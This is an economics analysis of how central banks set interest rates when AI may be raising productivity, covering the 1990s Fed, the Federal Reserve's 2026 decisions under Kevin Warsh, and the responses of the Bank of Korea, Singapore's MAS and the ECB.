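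Cukierman and Lippi argue in *Endogenous Monetary Policy with Unobserved Potential Output* that a central bank is likely to keep policy too tight for some time when potential output rises a lot and nobody can observe it directly. They think this partly explains the stable prices of the 1990s, and they reject the idea that policy was loose. If they are right, the Fed was restraining the economy without realising it and did not need unusual trust to keep inflation low. The high real interest rate of 1997 and Ball and Tchaidze's results both lend some support to this explanation.

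The credibility explanation also does not account for the forecasting errors of 1996 to 1998, when inflation was lower than people expected. Trust in the Fed can explain why they did not expect inflation to rise, but something besides their expectations must have been holding it down.

### What the promise would require after an overshoot

The same reasoning is much less favourable to a central bank that has missed its target for years. If the target is 2% and inflation has been 3% for five years, prices are 5% above the path they would have followed at 2%. Under a strict price-level target, the bank would then have to hold inflation at 1% for five years, or even lower for a shorter period.

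If the Taylor rule gave this price-level gap the same weight of 0.5 that it gives the output gap, the gap would add 2.5 percentage points to the policy rate. To cancel that increase, the bank would have to believe that a new technology had raised the economy's capacity by 5%. With the partial forgiveness of past errors that Gorodnichenko and Shapiro estimate for 1982–2003, the older errors would no longer count, but the remaining gap of about 1.3% would still add almost 0.7 points.

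The bank could instead declare that it will not make up for past errors, as an ordinary inflation target allows. It would then be like the first bank in the simulation, which raises inflation if it acts on an optimistic view of capacity that the public doesn't share. People who have watched prices climb for years without a correction have good reason to expect the same if the bank's optimism proves wrong. A central bank in this position, as the Fed has been since inflation passed 2% in 2021, therefore has a weaker case for acting on productivity gains that others cannot yet see.

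This argument is less damaging if the public blames the overshoot on events such as a war or a pandemic and still trusts the bank to bring inflation back to 2%. That trust keeps expected inflation from rising permanently, but it does not also assure firms that the bank will undo the next mistake.

In the late 1990s, inflation was repeatedly lower than forecast, so the Fed had no recent overshoot to correct and could have allowed slightly higher inflation without breaking any promise.

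### Skill or luck

Greenspan recognised the pickup in productivity early, but the FOMC did not plan to let unemployment fall to 4%. Blinder and Yellen call the experiment "largely inadvertent" and find it impossible to believe that the committee would have deliberately pushed unemployment below 5%. The Fed's staff repeatedly forecast a slowdown in growth that did not come. In Blinder and Yellen's view, the real experiment was that the Fed did not try to push unemployment back up to an earlier estimate of the natural rate. That took judgement, but less than foreseeing a technological revolution would have.

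In the simulations, faster productivity growth lowered inflation by 0.6 or 0.7 points, which would be more than half of the surprise in a typical year between 1996 and 1998. Wage behaviour lowered it by about as much or slightly more, and the dollar's effect grew from 0.4 points in 1996 to 1.2 in 1999. The lower natural rate explains nearly all of the difference between the Fed's interest rates and its earlier practice, but little about inflation by itself. If Gorodnichenko and Shapiro's model is roughly right, the Fed's credibility may have kept inflation from rising by several tenths of a point for every 1% of extra capacity that the public did not believe in.

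These amounts cannot simply be added together, because the causes are linked. Lagging pay is one reason the natural rate fell, the productivity boom helped strengthen the dollar, and cheap imports made the Fed's promises easier to believe. All of them also had the same visible result, lower inflation than unemployment seemed to justify. Separating their effects would require a period in which productivity accelerated while the dollar fell, or one in which pay kept up with productivity from the start.

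The effect of credibility would be the hardest to test, because that requires a central bank to set interest rates in expectation of higher productivity and be wrong. Productivity did accelerate in the 1990s, so it is unknown whether the Fed would have reversed a mistake, or whether firms would have trusted it to.

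## The Federal Reserve's AI argument and rate decisions in 2026

Kevin Warsh became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, after arguing that AI would hold inflation down and leave room for lower interest rates. In September the FOMC raised its rate for the first time in three years, and Warsh voted for the rise. By November nearly all Fed officials expected another rise in December, and many of them blamed the construction of AI data centres for part of the inflation.

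### The case for lower rates

Before he returned as chairman, Warsh, a Fed governor during the 2008 financial crisis, called AI structurally disinflationary, meaning that it would keep pushing costs down for years. He said it would let the economy grow faster without worsening inflation, which could allow the Fed to cut its rate, as Rugaber (2026) recalls in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the Fed to keep an open mind about productivity, as Greenspan had in the 1990s.

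The figures for 2026 support part of this argument. According to the Federal Reserve's September minutes, private-sector pay and benefits rose 3.3% in the year to June, and average hourly earnings rose 3.1% in the year to August. Both grew more slowly than a year earlier, although unemployment had fallen. If productivity was growing by about 2.5% a year, as the Chicago Fed estimated, unit labour costs were rising by 0.6% to 0.8%. Labour costs alone would then have kept inflation well below the Fed's 2% target.

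On this view, most of the excess inflation came from tariffs, oil and scarce computer chips. Higher interest rates cannot produce oil or chips, and they may discourage the investment that would relieve the shortages. A central bank that waits years for proof of faster productivity growth may also keep its rate too high, which is one of the two errors the BIS economists describe.

But the productivity figures are little evidence of AI's effects. Warsh himself pointed out that strong productivity growth came before the gains from adopting AI, Newsquawk reported. Anyone who expects AI to lower inflation has to assume that productivity will improve further, and that the current improvement will last until then.

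Cheaper production lowers inflation only if companies pass the savings on. Warsh (2026) noted in *In Our Time*, his August speech at the Fed's annual Jackson Hole meeting, that profits at the large companies in the S&P 500 had grown by more than 20% in a year and that margins were high by historical standards. Core prices were rising by more than 3% and unit labour costs by less than 1%, so companies must have kept some of the difference as profit and spent the rest on tariffs, energy and parts.

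The Taylor rule gives a rough estimate of how much hidden capacity a rate cut would have required. In August core inflation was 3.2%, and unemployment, at 4.1%, was almost exactly what FOMC policymakers considered normal in the long run. With an r* of 1%, the rule gives a policy rate of 4.8%. A rate of 3% would have been right only if potential output was 3.6% higher than the unemployment rate implied. If AI raised annual growth by 0.48 points, the median estimate in the BIS Bulletin, it would need more than seven years to add that much, and r* would have to stay at 1% throughout.

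### From votes for a cut to votes for a rise

| Meeting in 2026 | Decision | Votes against | Economic conditions at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hold at 3.5–3.75% | Miran and Waller, for a cut | Solid growth, inflation somewhat elevated |
| 16–17 June | Hold | None | Solid growth, steady unemployment, elevated inflation |
| 28–29 July | Hold | Hammack, Kashkari and Logan, for a rise | Unemployment 4.1%, inflation 3.7% |
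| 15–16 September | Rise to 3.75–4% | None | Unemployment 4.1%, inflation 3.6% |
| 27–28 October | Hold | Cook and Hammack, for a rise | First-half growth revised from 1.8% to 2.4%, inflation still elevated |

In January, before Warsh arrived, the dissenters wanted lower rates. Awesome Capital (2026), a financial blog, quotes minutes in which several policymakers expected continuing productivity gains to support growth. Then the conflict in Iran pushed up oil prices. By the end of April, the Federal Reserve (2026) attributed part of the elevated inflation to global energy prices and left its rate unchanged.

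All twelve voters supported the Federal Reserve's statement after Warsh's first meeting, in June. It described productivity growth and capital investment as strong and inflation as elevated. The minutes, which TrendMacro's *Data Insights* (2026) reproduces, show more disagreement. Most policymakers thought economic growth was outpacing potential output, partly because of AI investment, and that this could make inflation more persistent. Many expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of technology products and electricity. Only some mentioned that AI would eventually reduce production costs and increase supply.

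The FOMC was therefore already discussing the timing mismatch that the BIS economists described six weeks later, and more members worried about AI's early boost to demand than counted on its later boost to supply. According to Axios, a third group was more confident that falling energy prices would calm inflation, a view that had little to do with AI.

Investors quickly went from expecting a rate cut to expecting a rise. In a survey before the June meeting, the typical respondent expected no change until early 2027 and then a cut, according to the Federal Reserve. By the July meeting, market prices implied about a one-in-three chance of an immediate rise and fully reflected a rise by September, according to the Federal Reserve's July minutes.

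That meeting began on the day the BIS Bulletin appeared. According to the Federal Reserve's announcement, the FOMC held its rate, but Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, the presidents of the Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas Feds, voted for a quarter-point rise. Warsh later explained that most of his colleagues wanted more information on supply chains, investment and geopolitics. They did not expect to wait long. Many thought tightening would probably be necessary if inflation did not fall, according to minutes quoted by the ABA Banking Journal.

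### The September rise

On 16 September, Warsh said that a quarter-point rise would bring inflation back to 2% sooner (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Prices had risen by about 3.6% in the year to August, and by 3.2% excluding food and energy. Inflation had been above target for more than five years. Unemployment was 4.1%, and hiring, earnings and business investment had all improved. Warsh thought it hard to describe financial conditions as restrictive, so he presented the rise as removing some stimulus.

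The real policy rate supports that description. The midpoint of the Fed's new range was about 3.9% and inflation was 3.6%, so the real rate was only 0.3%, or 0.7% using core inflation. Paulson's three productivity scenarios imply an r* of between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the Fed was applying little restraint under any of them.

The FOMC members' projections implied that most of the tightening would come from falling inflation. The median projection had inflation falling from 3.7% in 2026 to 2.3% in 2027, with the policy rate at 4.1% at the end of both years. That would raise the real rate to about 1.8% with only another quarter-point rise in the policy rate. Falling inflation also accounted for most of the tightening in 1997. But if inflation stayed at 3.6%, a policy rate of 4.1% would give a real rate of only 0.5%, so the plan depended heavily on the high inflation being temporary.

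Statisticians were also about to change how they measured inflation. The new method lowered the staff's estimate of core inflation from 3.4% to 3.2%. Under the Taylor rule, that difference lowers the prescribed policy rate by 0.3 points, slightly more than the FOMC's increase.

The choice of index mattered even more. The 3.2% comes from the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Fed uses to define its target. Core inflation in the consumer price index was only 2.4%. If that better reflected underlying inflation, the Taylor rule gave 3.6% instead of 4.8%, and the FOMC had no need to raise rates. At Jackson Hole, Warsh had said that the various measures showed much the same thing because all of them were above 2%. But a gap of 0.8 points between two of them matters a lot for deciding how far to raise rates.

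In his prepared statement, Warsh called productivity growth strong but did not mention AI or use productivity as a reason to wait. No FOMC member voted to wait either. Mueller (2026), in *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*, emphasised Warsh's split with the president who had appointed him. Trump wanted lower rates, so the AI argument had always suited him. If Warsh had used it to justify another delay, companies might have doubted that he would correct the mistake if AI raised productivity less than expected. The vote to raise rates made that doubt less likely.

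### How much of the inflation came from AI

The Fed's staff attributed the rise in inflation over the previous year mostly to earlier tariff increases, higher energy and other input costs caused by geopolitical events, and higher prices for technology goods caused by the AI boom. They did not say how much each had contributed, but other figures in the September minutes and Warsh's speeches give some idea.

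Total inflation was 0.4 points higher than core inflation, so household energy and food bills directly explain only a small part of the overshoot. Core inflation was still 1.2 points above target. Those 1.2 points include most of the effect of tariffs, AI's effect on electronics prices, and the cost of the energy companies use to make and transport other goods.

The direct effect of AI on inflation is probably modest because households spend only a small part of their income on electronics. For example, if computers, phones and similar goods make up 2% of consumer spending and their prices rise by 10%, that adds 0.2 percentage points to inflation. Higher electricity prices would add to that, but the prices of rent, restaurant meals and haircuts do not depend much on the price of memory chips.

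Inflation had also spread too widely for electronics to explain. Warsh divided the PCE index into its 199 components and found that prices in 54% of them had risen by more than 3% in a year. In the two decades before the pandemic, the usual share was 32%. The difference is more than forty kinds of goods and services, most with no obvious connection to data centres.

AI may have had a larger effect by raising total demand. Business investment in equipment and in intangible assets such as software had grown by about 9% in a year, and Warsh attributed more than half of this year's growth in capital spending to AI. The builders, electricians and engineers paid through this investment spend their earnings in the rest of the economy. Some of the demand goes abroad, however, as the September minutes also record strong imports of high-tech equipment. Nobody at the Fed has published an estimate separating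 this effect from ordinary growth in consumer spending.

The distinction matters because interest rates affect these causes differently. A tariff raises prices once, and after a year the increase drops out of the inflation rate unless other prices follow. An oil shock can also reverse by itself, and chip prices should rise more slowly once manufacturers build more factories. The Fed would usually try not to raise rates in response to any of the three. But if AI investment is overheating the whole economy, waiting does not help while the investment continues, and higher rates are the standard remedy.

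Evidence of the direct effect became clearer in the autumn. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Several Fed officials said in November that AI was adding to inflation by increasing demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper, Rugaber reported.

### The October hold

By the October meeting the economy looked stronger than it had in September. Statisticians had revised growth in the first half of the year from 1.8% to 2.4%. In the October *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) estimated that in the third quarter consumer spending had grown by more than 3% and business investment by about 10%. Energy prices had risen again. All this favoured another rate rise, but the FOMC voted ten to two to hold its rate. Hammack again voted for a rise, as did Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump has been trying to dismiss.

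Warsh's reason was that the FOMC needed more information. Financial conditions had tightened for some households and companies since September, though he still refused to call them tight. According to the minutes, quoted at length in *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网, many of the majority wanted to find out how long demand for AI investment would last, how financing conditions would change, how the September rise was affecting the economy, and what would happen abroad.

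This is close to the gradual, data-dependent approach that the BIS economists recommended, but that advice leaves much room for disagreement. Some policymakers looked at the same data and wanted to raise the rate immediately. A few of them warned that delay could entrench high inflation or force the Fed to tighten more abruptly later. A few who supported the hold called it "a close call", a phrase that Rogers (2026) highlights in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*.

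The policymakers also disagreed about where the inflation was coming from. Many said demand from the AI boom still exceeded supply and was pushing up the prices of consumer technology. Several thought the pressure was spreading beyond the industries that data centres directly affect. Some added that if new capacity arrived more slowly than expected, the investment boom could raise demand further above supply. In deciding on rates, the FOMC faced the risk that the BIS economists describe in their warning about keeping rates too low.

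Most policymakers nevertheless expected inflation to fall eventually as the effects of tariffs, energy and AI construction faded. But according to *Fed minutes* (Rugaber, 2026), a "vast majority" of the 19 worried that inflation might persist even if all three faded. Nearly all thought that further rate rises would probably be appropriate.

According to the same minutes, almost all the policymakers also discussed the risk that AI investments would earn less than investors hoped, which would call for the opposite policy. Most noted that AI companies' debt was growing fast, much of it through complicated and opaque arrangements. The staff pointed to leases that do not appear on companies' balance sheets and to AI firms that finance one another. For example, a chip maker might invest in a customer that uses the money to buy its chips. If the customer fails, the chip maker loses both the investment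 and the sales, so losses could spread faster than the companies' separate accounts suggest.

Warsh also announced that the FOMC would vote on rates less often. One of its eight meetings in 2027, and two in 2028, will deal only with long-term strategy. That leaves six rate decisions in 2028, an average of about two months apart instead of six and a half weeks. More time for strategy may help the FOMC think about AI, but a bet on productivity is safer when the committee can reverse it quickly.

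### How Warsh's account changed

Warsh's early speeches as chairman were optimistic about AI. Around the time of the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, in early July, he spoke of a revolution and said that the United States would probably be a "big winner", as ABC News' *'Revolution'* (2026) reported. Later that month he told Congress that AI was perhaps the most significant economic change of his adult lifetime. He compared it with earlier technologies that had made the country richer, and according to FedScoop he expected more work and higher wages if AI followed their pattern.

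At Jackson Hole on 28 August, he mainly raised questions about AI. He asked whether and when it would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, whether it would help workers or compete with them, and whether later systems would need even more capital or less. He also did not know who would end up with the profits. He noted that the two leading AI companies were reportedly selling more than $100 billion of AI services a year, over six times as much as a year earlier. Those sales are evidence of demand, but they do not measure how much more customers produce with the technology.

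Warsh also said that the Fed can only infer the economy's supply side. Greenspan faced the same problem in 1996, but Warsh drew a stricter conclusion. The Fed would have to be confident that underlying inflation was moving towards 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed", and otherwise it would have work to do. Under that test, a policymaker who believes in hidden capacity has to wait until it shows up in inflation. Greenspan's FOMC met a similar test fairly easily in 1996 because core inflation was already falling.

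In mid-October Warsh again said that AI could raise productivity significantly, but over the medium term and with an uncertain transition, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Chair Warsh Says AI Could Boost US Economic Productivity* (2026). He gave his most cautious account on 16 November in San Francisco, where he described three scenarios the Fed's staff had begun to model. He spoke of "super intelligence" instead of AI because Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that term. *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026) summarises the scenarios and reports that Warsh called them illustrations, not forecasts.

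| What AI does | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Raises productivity, with gains for both workers and owners of capital | Above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
| Raises productivity but displaces many workers | Above its long-run average | Above the full-employment level |
| Disappoints investors after heavy spending | Slows, then recovers without the productivity gains | Rises |

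Warsh did not say what interest rate each scenario would require. In the most favourable one, r* would probably rise. Jefferson had repeated three days earlier that AI could lead to higher interest rates over time even if inflation declined. If AI displaces workers, the right rate depends on whether they can fill other jobs, as in the BIS Bulletin. The case for lower rates is clearest if AI disappoints, because demand and r* would both fall, but this is nearly the reverse of Warsh's original argument.

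None of the scenarios deals with inflation during the construction boom. Rugaber notes that Warsh did not mention inflation at all, although it was the main concern of many of his colleagues and the latest data had just shown it accelerating. Warsh has stopped arguing that AI justifies lower rates now, but he has not withdrawn his claim that it will eventually hold prices down. The two positions are consistent if the gains are still some years away.

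### The Productivity and Jobs Task Force

Warsh gave the San Francisco speech at a conference of the Productivity and Jobs Task Force, one of five groups he had announced after his first meeting in June. The others cover the Fed's communications, balance sheet, data sources and inflation framework, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026).

The group has to assess how quickly AI and similar technologies are spreading, how far they reach, and what they imply for the Fed's employment and inflation goals. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists three leaders: Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, an executive vice president of Microsoft who runs its Xbox business.

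All three know how companies are using AI well before official statistics can show it. Greenspan relied on similar contacts in the 1990s. But all three have ties to companies that benefit from high expectations of AI, and only Jones is an economist. Brown (2026) reported in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that technology executives at the conference described large productivity gains and that Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's effect. Executives can report what has changed in their own firms, but they are less able to judge whether slower adopters will follow or whether one firm's gain is a competitor's loss.

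Warsh limited the group's influence in August by saying that its recommendations would come later and had no bearing on current decisions. The September rate rise is consistent with that. The group's work could matter more in 2027 if the FOMC has to decide whether falling inflation comes from AI or from the end of the oil and tariff shocks.

### The argument over the December meeting

The FOMC meets next on 8–9 December. Christopher Waller, who voted in January to cut rates, has argued for raising them by more than the usual quarter point. On 18 November he told CNBC that inflation was "headed in the wrong direction" and spreading. At the October meeting, two policymakers had already raised the possibility of a half-point increase if the data were bad.

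The September figures support Waller's view. If 4.8% is the right rate, the Fed still needs to raise its rate by almost a full percentage point. Four quarter-point rises at successive meetings would take until spring, and starting with half a point would save only one meeting. The larger rise would therefore serve mainly to signal to companies setting next year's prices that the Fed will not tolerate a sixth or seventh year of high inflation. It might also frighten investors who are already nervous about AI companies' debts.

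Two outside economists, Torsten Slok and Robin Brooks, warn that the Fed is tightening based on old data while AI investment is weakening. Warsh himself had described this danger at Jackson Hole, where he said policymakers easily mistake yesterday's news for what is happening now. Third-quarter investment figures reflect orders companies placed months earlier, and a December rate rise will have much of its effect well into 2027.

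Some evidence from financial markets supports the warning. In September, according to the Federal Reserve, investors were still demanding unusually high interest on the bonds of the largest cloud-computing companies, although the staff member responsible for markets attributed this to the large number of bonds on sale and their long terms. On 16 November, Nvidia led another sell-off in technology shares. But AI shares can fall without companies cancelling data centres, and the latest official figures showed investment growing at about 10%.

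Even a modest slowdown in AI-related investment could matter, because that investment was adding about one percentage point to annual growth early in 2026. If companies held their spending steady, that contribution would disappear, though part of the loss would fall on foreign suppliers. After a year, output would be up to 1% lower than if spending had kept growing. The Taylor rule would then give a rate half a point lower, and r* would probably have fallen too.

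The charge of relying on old data is less convincing for inflation. In August, Warsh reported that prices had risen by 3.7% over twelve months but at an annual rate of 4.1% over the latest six. That implies a rate of about 3.3% over the previous six months, so the twelve-month figure understated recent inflation. Much of the acceleration came from oil prices, which may fall back, but the October data showed inflation rising again.

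Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*, also argues that the Fed cannot cool the AI boom by raising rates and that ordinary households and businesses will pay for the attempt. A company that expects to earn 15% a year from a data centre will still build it if its loan costs 7% instead of 6%. For a household borrowing $400,000 over thirty years, the same increase adds about $260 to the monthly payment. US mortgage rates have been above 7% in recent months, and home sales have fallen.

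This objection was stronger when technology companies paid for their data centres out of profits. They now borrow heavily, so higher borrowing costs affect them more. Their borrowing may also be one reason those costs have risen. According to market commentary cited in the September minutes, competition from AI companies for investors' money had helped to push up government bond yields. If that is right, AI is already raising interest rates through the investment channel that Jefferson described, contrary to the bond-market evidence from the first half of the decade.

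In the BIS economists' terms, Waller and the October dissenters fear that the Fed will set its rate too low because it underestimates demand, while Slok and Brooks fear that it will set the rate too high because it overestimates demand. Before he became chairman, Warsh also thought rates might be too high, but his reason was that the Fed was underestimating supply. If Slok and Brooks are right, lower rates would only replace spending that AI companies had cut, and the economy would have no extra capacity.

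As of 5 December the outcome was not yet known, but investors had put the chance of a rate rise at nearly 95% after the October minutes came out.

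## How other central banks have read the AI boom

South Korea's central bank raised its interest rate three times between July and November 2026, largely because of the AI boom. Singapore's central bank tightened policy twice, mainly because of energy prices. The European Central Bank (ECB) has discussed AI at length, but AI has had little visible effect on its rate decisions. The boom affects all three economies mostly through export and import prices. The Fed worries more about the data centres companies are building in the United States.

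### Who gains when chips get dearer

A country's terms of trade are its export prices relative to its import prices. Suppose a country sells chips abroad and spends the proceeds on oil and machinery. If chip prices rise by 20% and import prices by 5%, the same number of chips buys about 14% more imports. The country is richer without producing more. Real GDP excludes this gain because it measures the volume of production, but a related statistic, real gross domestic income, includes it.

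South Korea's real GDP grew by 0.6% in the second quarter of 2026, while its real gross domestic income grew by 3.6%, according to the research firm TrendForce's *South Korea raises rates for the first time*. Aldasoro and colleagues also report sizeable gains for Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore. Few companies receive this income directly. Five firms earned 43% of South Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier.

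Countries that import equipment for their data centres have to pay the higher prices. Aldasoro and colleagues find that the terms of trade have weakened in economies with better digital infrastructure, and they attribute this partly to more expensive AI hardware. A correlation across countries cannot show how much of the weakening is due to hardware, because import bills also include energy and other goods.

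A central bank in an exporting country has to judge how much of the windfall people will spend at home. If national income rises by 3% and people spend a third of the increase, with half of that spending going to imports, demand for domestic output rises by 0.5%. The Taylor rule then gives a policy rate 0.25 percentage points higher. If companies keep the whole windfall in foreign bank accounts, the central bank has no reason to change the rate.

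In an importing country, prices rise, which is a reason to raise rates, but purchasing power falls, which is a reason to cut them. A central bank that expects import prices to rise only once may sensibly leave rates unchanged.

### South Korea: raising rates before the windfall is spent

The Bank of Korea cut its rate from 3.5% to 2.5% between October 2024 and May 2025, then held it there for more than a year. By the spring of 2026, the war in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices, which usually makes rate decisions difficult for an oil-importing country's central bank because inflation rises as growth slows. But in May the Bank judged that strong chip exports outweighed the damage from the war and signalled that it would raise rates later in the year, as The Korea Times' *BOK lifts 2026 growth forecast to 2.6% from 2%* (2026) reported.

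In June the Bank's governor, Shin (2026), said in *76th Anniversary of the Bank of Korea* that the economy had grown by 1.8% in the first quarter and that incomes had grown much faster because chip prices had risen. Inflation had reached about 3%. He saw no significant conflict between controlling inflation and supporting growth, and wanted to "raise the Base Rate before it is too late". The oil shock was a reason to raise rates, and the chip boom meant that growth was not too weak for an increase.

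Shin also worried about rising house prices in Seoul and about investors borrowing to buy shares. He could not count on the export windfall to strengthen the won and make imports cheaper, as such windfalls often do. Foreign investors were taking money out of Korean shares, and the won stayed weak, at around 1,500 to the dollar.

The Bank of Korea raised its rate by a quarter point in July and again in August. In October all seven board members voted to hold it at 3%, and the Bank described the pause as the "payoff" from having moved early (Park, 2026, *BOK keeps rate steady at 3%, but further hikes remain on table*). On 26 November it raised the rate to 3.25% and its growth forecasts to 3.9% for 2026 and 4.1% for 2027, the latter up from 2.9% in August. *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (Lee, 2026) calls the change to the 2027 forecast the largest since the Bank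 began publishing such forecasts in 2008.

The Bank of Korea's policy is still not very tight. Like the Fed, it has mostly been removing stimulus. In May, with a policy rate of 2.5% and inflation of about 3%, the real rate was around −0.5%. By late November it was about 0.5%, because the policy rate had risen by 0.75 percentage points and inflation had slipped to 2.8%.

The November decision was harder to justify than the earlier ones because households had not yet benefited much from the boom. Consumer spending fell by 0.2% in the third quarter, while the economy grew by 1%. Shin put the chip companies' operating profits for the year at nearly 700 trillion won, more than a fifth of projected national income. Lee quotes him as saying that the money "will not disappear into a black hole", because it will return to the economy through taxes, dividends and investment. Shin described the rate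 rise as preemptive.

Two board members, Hwang Kun-il and Lee Soo-hyung, voted to keep the rate at 3%. The Bank's policy statement, reproduced in full in 이 (2026), *'기준금리 0.25%p 인상'⋯황건일·이수형 위원 동결 의견*, contains some support for waiting. Share prices had fallen sharply on fears that AI investment was slowing, and the public's short-term inflation expectations had edged down from 2.7% to 2.6%. If chip prices drop before the profits reach households, the Bank will have raised rates to restrain spending that never happens. However, core inflation was also 2.8%, and prices of both services and durable goods were rising quickly, so oil alone cannot explain the overshoot. The dissenters disagreed mainly about timing. Every board member was open to further rises within six months, according to Morningstar's *Bank of Korea Resumes Rate Hikes as AI Boom Fuels Growth* (2026).

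Shin clearly fears setting rates too low more than setting them too high. AI affected the Bank's actions as well as its words. But the November statement treats the chip boom as a source of exports, investment and income, and does not mention productivity.

### Singapore: tightening through the currency

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) conducts monetary policy through the exchange rate instead of a policy rate. It lets the Singapore dollar rise gradually, within a band, against a basket of its trading partners' currencies, and tightens policy by allowing a faster rise. According to *MAS keeps Singdollar appreciation rate unchanged but warns of elevated inflation* (Subhani, 2026), this suits Singapore because the exchange rate affects inflation there much more than interest rates do. Exports and imports add up to more than 300% of GDP, and almost 40 cents of every dollar people spend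 there goes on imports.

In August Singapore's government raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 2–4% to 4.5–5.5%, and the trade ministry said the AI investment boom had been stronger than expected. MAS, the central bank, expected technology industries to contribute most of the year's growth, compared with about half in 2025. It also expected output to be 0.7% above potential, according to Business Today's *AI Boom To Keep Singapore Economy Firm Despite Oil And Tariff Risks* (2026). Under the Taylor rule, a gap of that size would add 0.35 percentage points to a central bank's policy rate.

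MAS tightened in April and July, citing energy. FocusEconomics attributes the July decision to MAS's view that the oil shock would last and spread to more consumer prices. AI's contribution was probably indirect, as in South Korea. A stronger currency makes imported oil cheaper in Singapore dollars, but it also reduces what exporters earn when they convert their foreign revenue. Exporters can bear that more easily while customers are competing for their chips. If exports had been weak, MAS would have had more reason to tolerate imported inflation.

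In October MAS left its policy unchanged, surprising ten of the eleven economists polled, according to Morningstar's *Singapore Central Bank Unexpectedly Holds Policy Steady as Growth Slows* (2026). Core inflation had risen from 1.5% in the second quarter to 2.1% in July and August, and oil cost about $106 a barrel. But MAS thought the currency's existing upward path would be enough to bring inflation down gradually in 2027.

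MAS's forecast for AI may also have encouraged it to wait. It expects AI-related activity to slow in the second half of 2027, and Xinhua's *Singapore central bank keeps monetary policy unchanged as inflation outlook remains manageable* (2026) reports that MAS expects growth to moderate as the AI cycle loses momentum and global financial conditions tighten. Some of the effect of further tightening in October 2026 would have come just as that slowdown began.

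A reversal could be much worse than a slowdown. Chia Der Jiun, who heads MAS, told a forum in Shanghai that global growth and share prices relied heavily on AI and "could slow sharply or reverse" if investors reconsidered their assumptions, TechNode Global reported. Economists surveyed by MAS most often named a bursting AI bubble and a longer or wider war in the Middle East as risks to growth, according to Business Today's *Singapore Economists Raise 2026 Growth Forecast To 5% On AI Boom* (2026). If technology accounts for more than half of 5% growth, a halt in the technology industries' expansion would bring growth below 2.5%. If those industries shrank, a currency that was still rising would make Singapore's remaining exports harder to sell.

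MAS therefore risks making both errors, but at different times. In the first half of 2026, the greater risk was that it would do too little about imported inflation, but by late 2027 the greater risk may be that it keeps the currency too strong.

### The euro area: importing the boom

Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, doubts that Europeans will spend income gains from AI before they receive them. In his July speech, he said it was hardly realistic to assume people know how large the productivity gains will be or how long they will last. He also said that people adjust their habits slowly and that many do not know whether AI will raise their income or eliminate their job. If they wait to find out before spending more, the early burst of inflation that standard models predict would be much weaker.

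Lane was more concerned about energy. Data centres increase the demand for electricity, and prices rise until supply catches up. He cited an ECB study of an extreme case, in which gas supplies all the power that AI data centres use. In that case, gas prices in Europe and Asia could rise by around 9% by 2026, but AI data centres would account for only about two percentage points of that increase.

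That effect is small compared with the war's. Energy prices in the euro area were 18.9% higher in September than a year earlier, and overall inflation was 3.8%, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Holds Rates as Lagarde Warns Fiscal Uncertainty May Curb Consumption* (2026). If energy makes up about a tenth of household spending, energy prices added about 1.9 points to inflation, and other prices rose by about 2% on average. A 2% rise in every household energy price, which is more than the study implies, would have added 0.2 points.

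How AI affects the euro area in the longer run depends on where companies build and use it. Lane describes three possibilities:

- AI activity stays concentrated in the United States and China, with most of the hardware coming from Asia. Europe then has little extra investment or energy demand of its own, but still pays more for commodities and for goods that AI companies also need.
- The technology spreads widely in Europe and requires local investment. Demand then rises in the euro area too, with more pressure on prices.
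- Investors move capital from Europe to the United States and China, while European firms license foreign AI. European incomes could rise with little domestic investment, which would push r* down in Europe.

The last of these would make American estimates of r* a poor guide for the ECB. If AI raised r* in the United States and lowered it in Europe, an ECB that copied the Fed's reasoning would set its rate too high. But Lane's conclusion is open to question, because American demand for capital could raise European interest rates even if European firms invested less. Savings that Europeans invest in American data centres are no longer available to borrowers at home.

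The possible productivity gains currently matter less for rates than inflation does. In March, according to teiss' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth*, Lane estimated that AI would add at least 1.5 percentage points to euro-area productivity growth over ten years if it spread as the internet had, and more than 4 points if firms kept adopting it at the current pace and it reached at least half the economy. The difference is about 0.25 points a year. If the ECB relied on the wrong estimate for two years, it would misjudge potential output by 0.5%, which would change the Taylor rule's rate by a quarter of a point. Inflation at 3.8% instead of 2% changes that rate by 2.7 points.

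The ECB kept its deposit rate at 2.5% on 29 October, with inflation near double the target, according to Euronews' *ECB holds rates at 2.5%* (2026). The real rate was about −1.3%, well below the Fed's. That rate is defensible if energy prices soon stop rising, but much too low if the increases spread to wages and other prices. The choice depends much more on energy than on AI. In his March speech, *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane described AI's effects on productivity, employment and inflation as limited and uncertain so far. He has not said which error worries him more. In July he recommended a data-dependent approach, as the BIS economists did.

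Most policymakers at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, from 29 June to 1 July, thought it risky to cut rates in anticipation of a leap in productivity that had not yet arrived, according to The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026). ECB president Christine Lagarde shared a panel there with Warsh, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England and Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada. She acknowledged that Europe lagged in AI investment and had few of the leading companies, and described Europe and the United States as "sort of hostage to each other" in making progress. For the ECB, both the price pressure and the eventual productivity gains therefore depend heavily on decisions by foreign companies.

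### Why 1996 is a poor guide outside the United States

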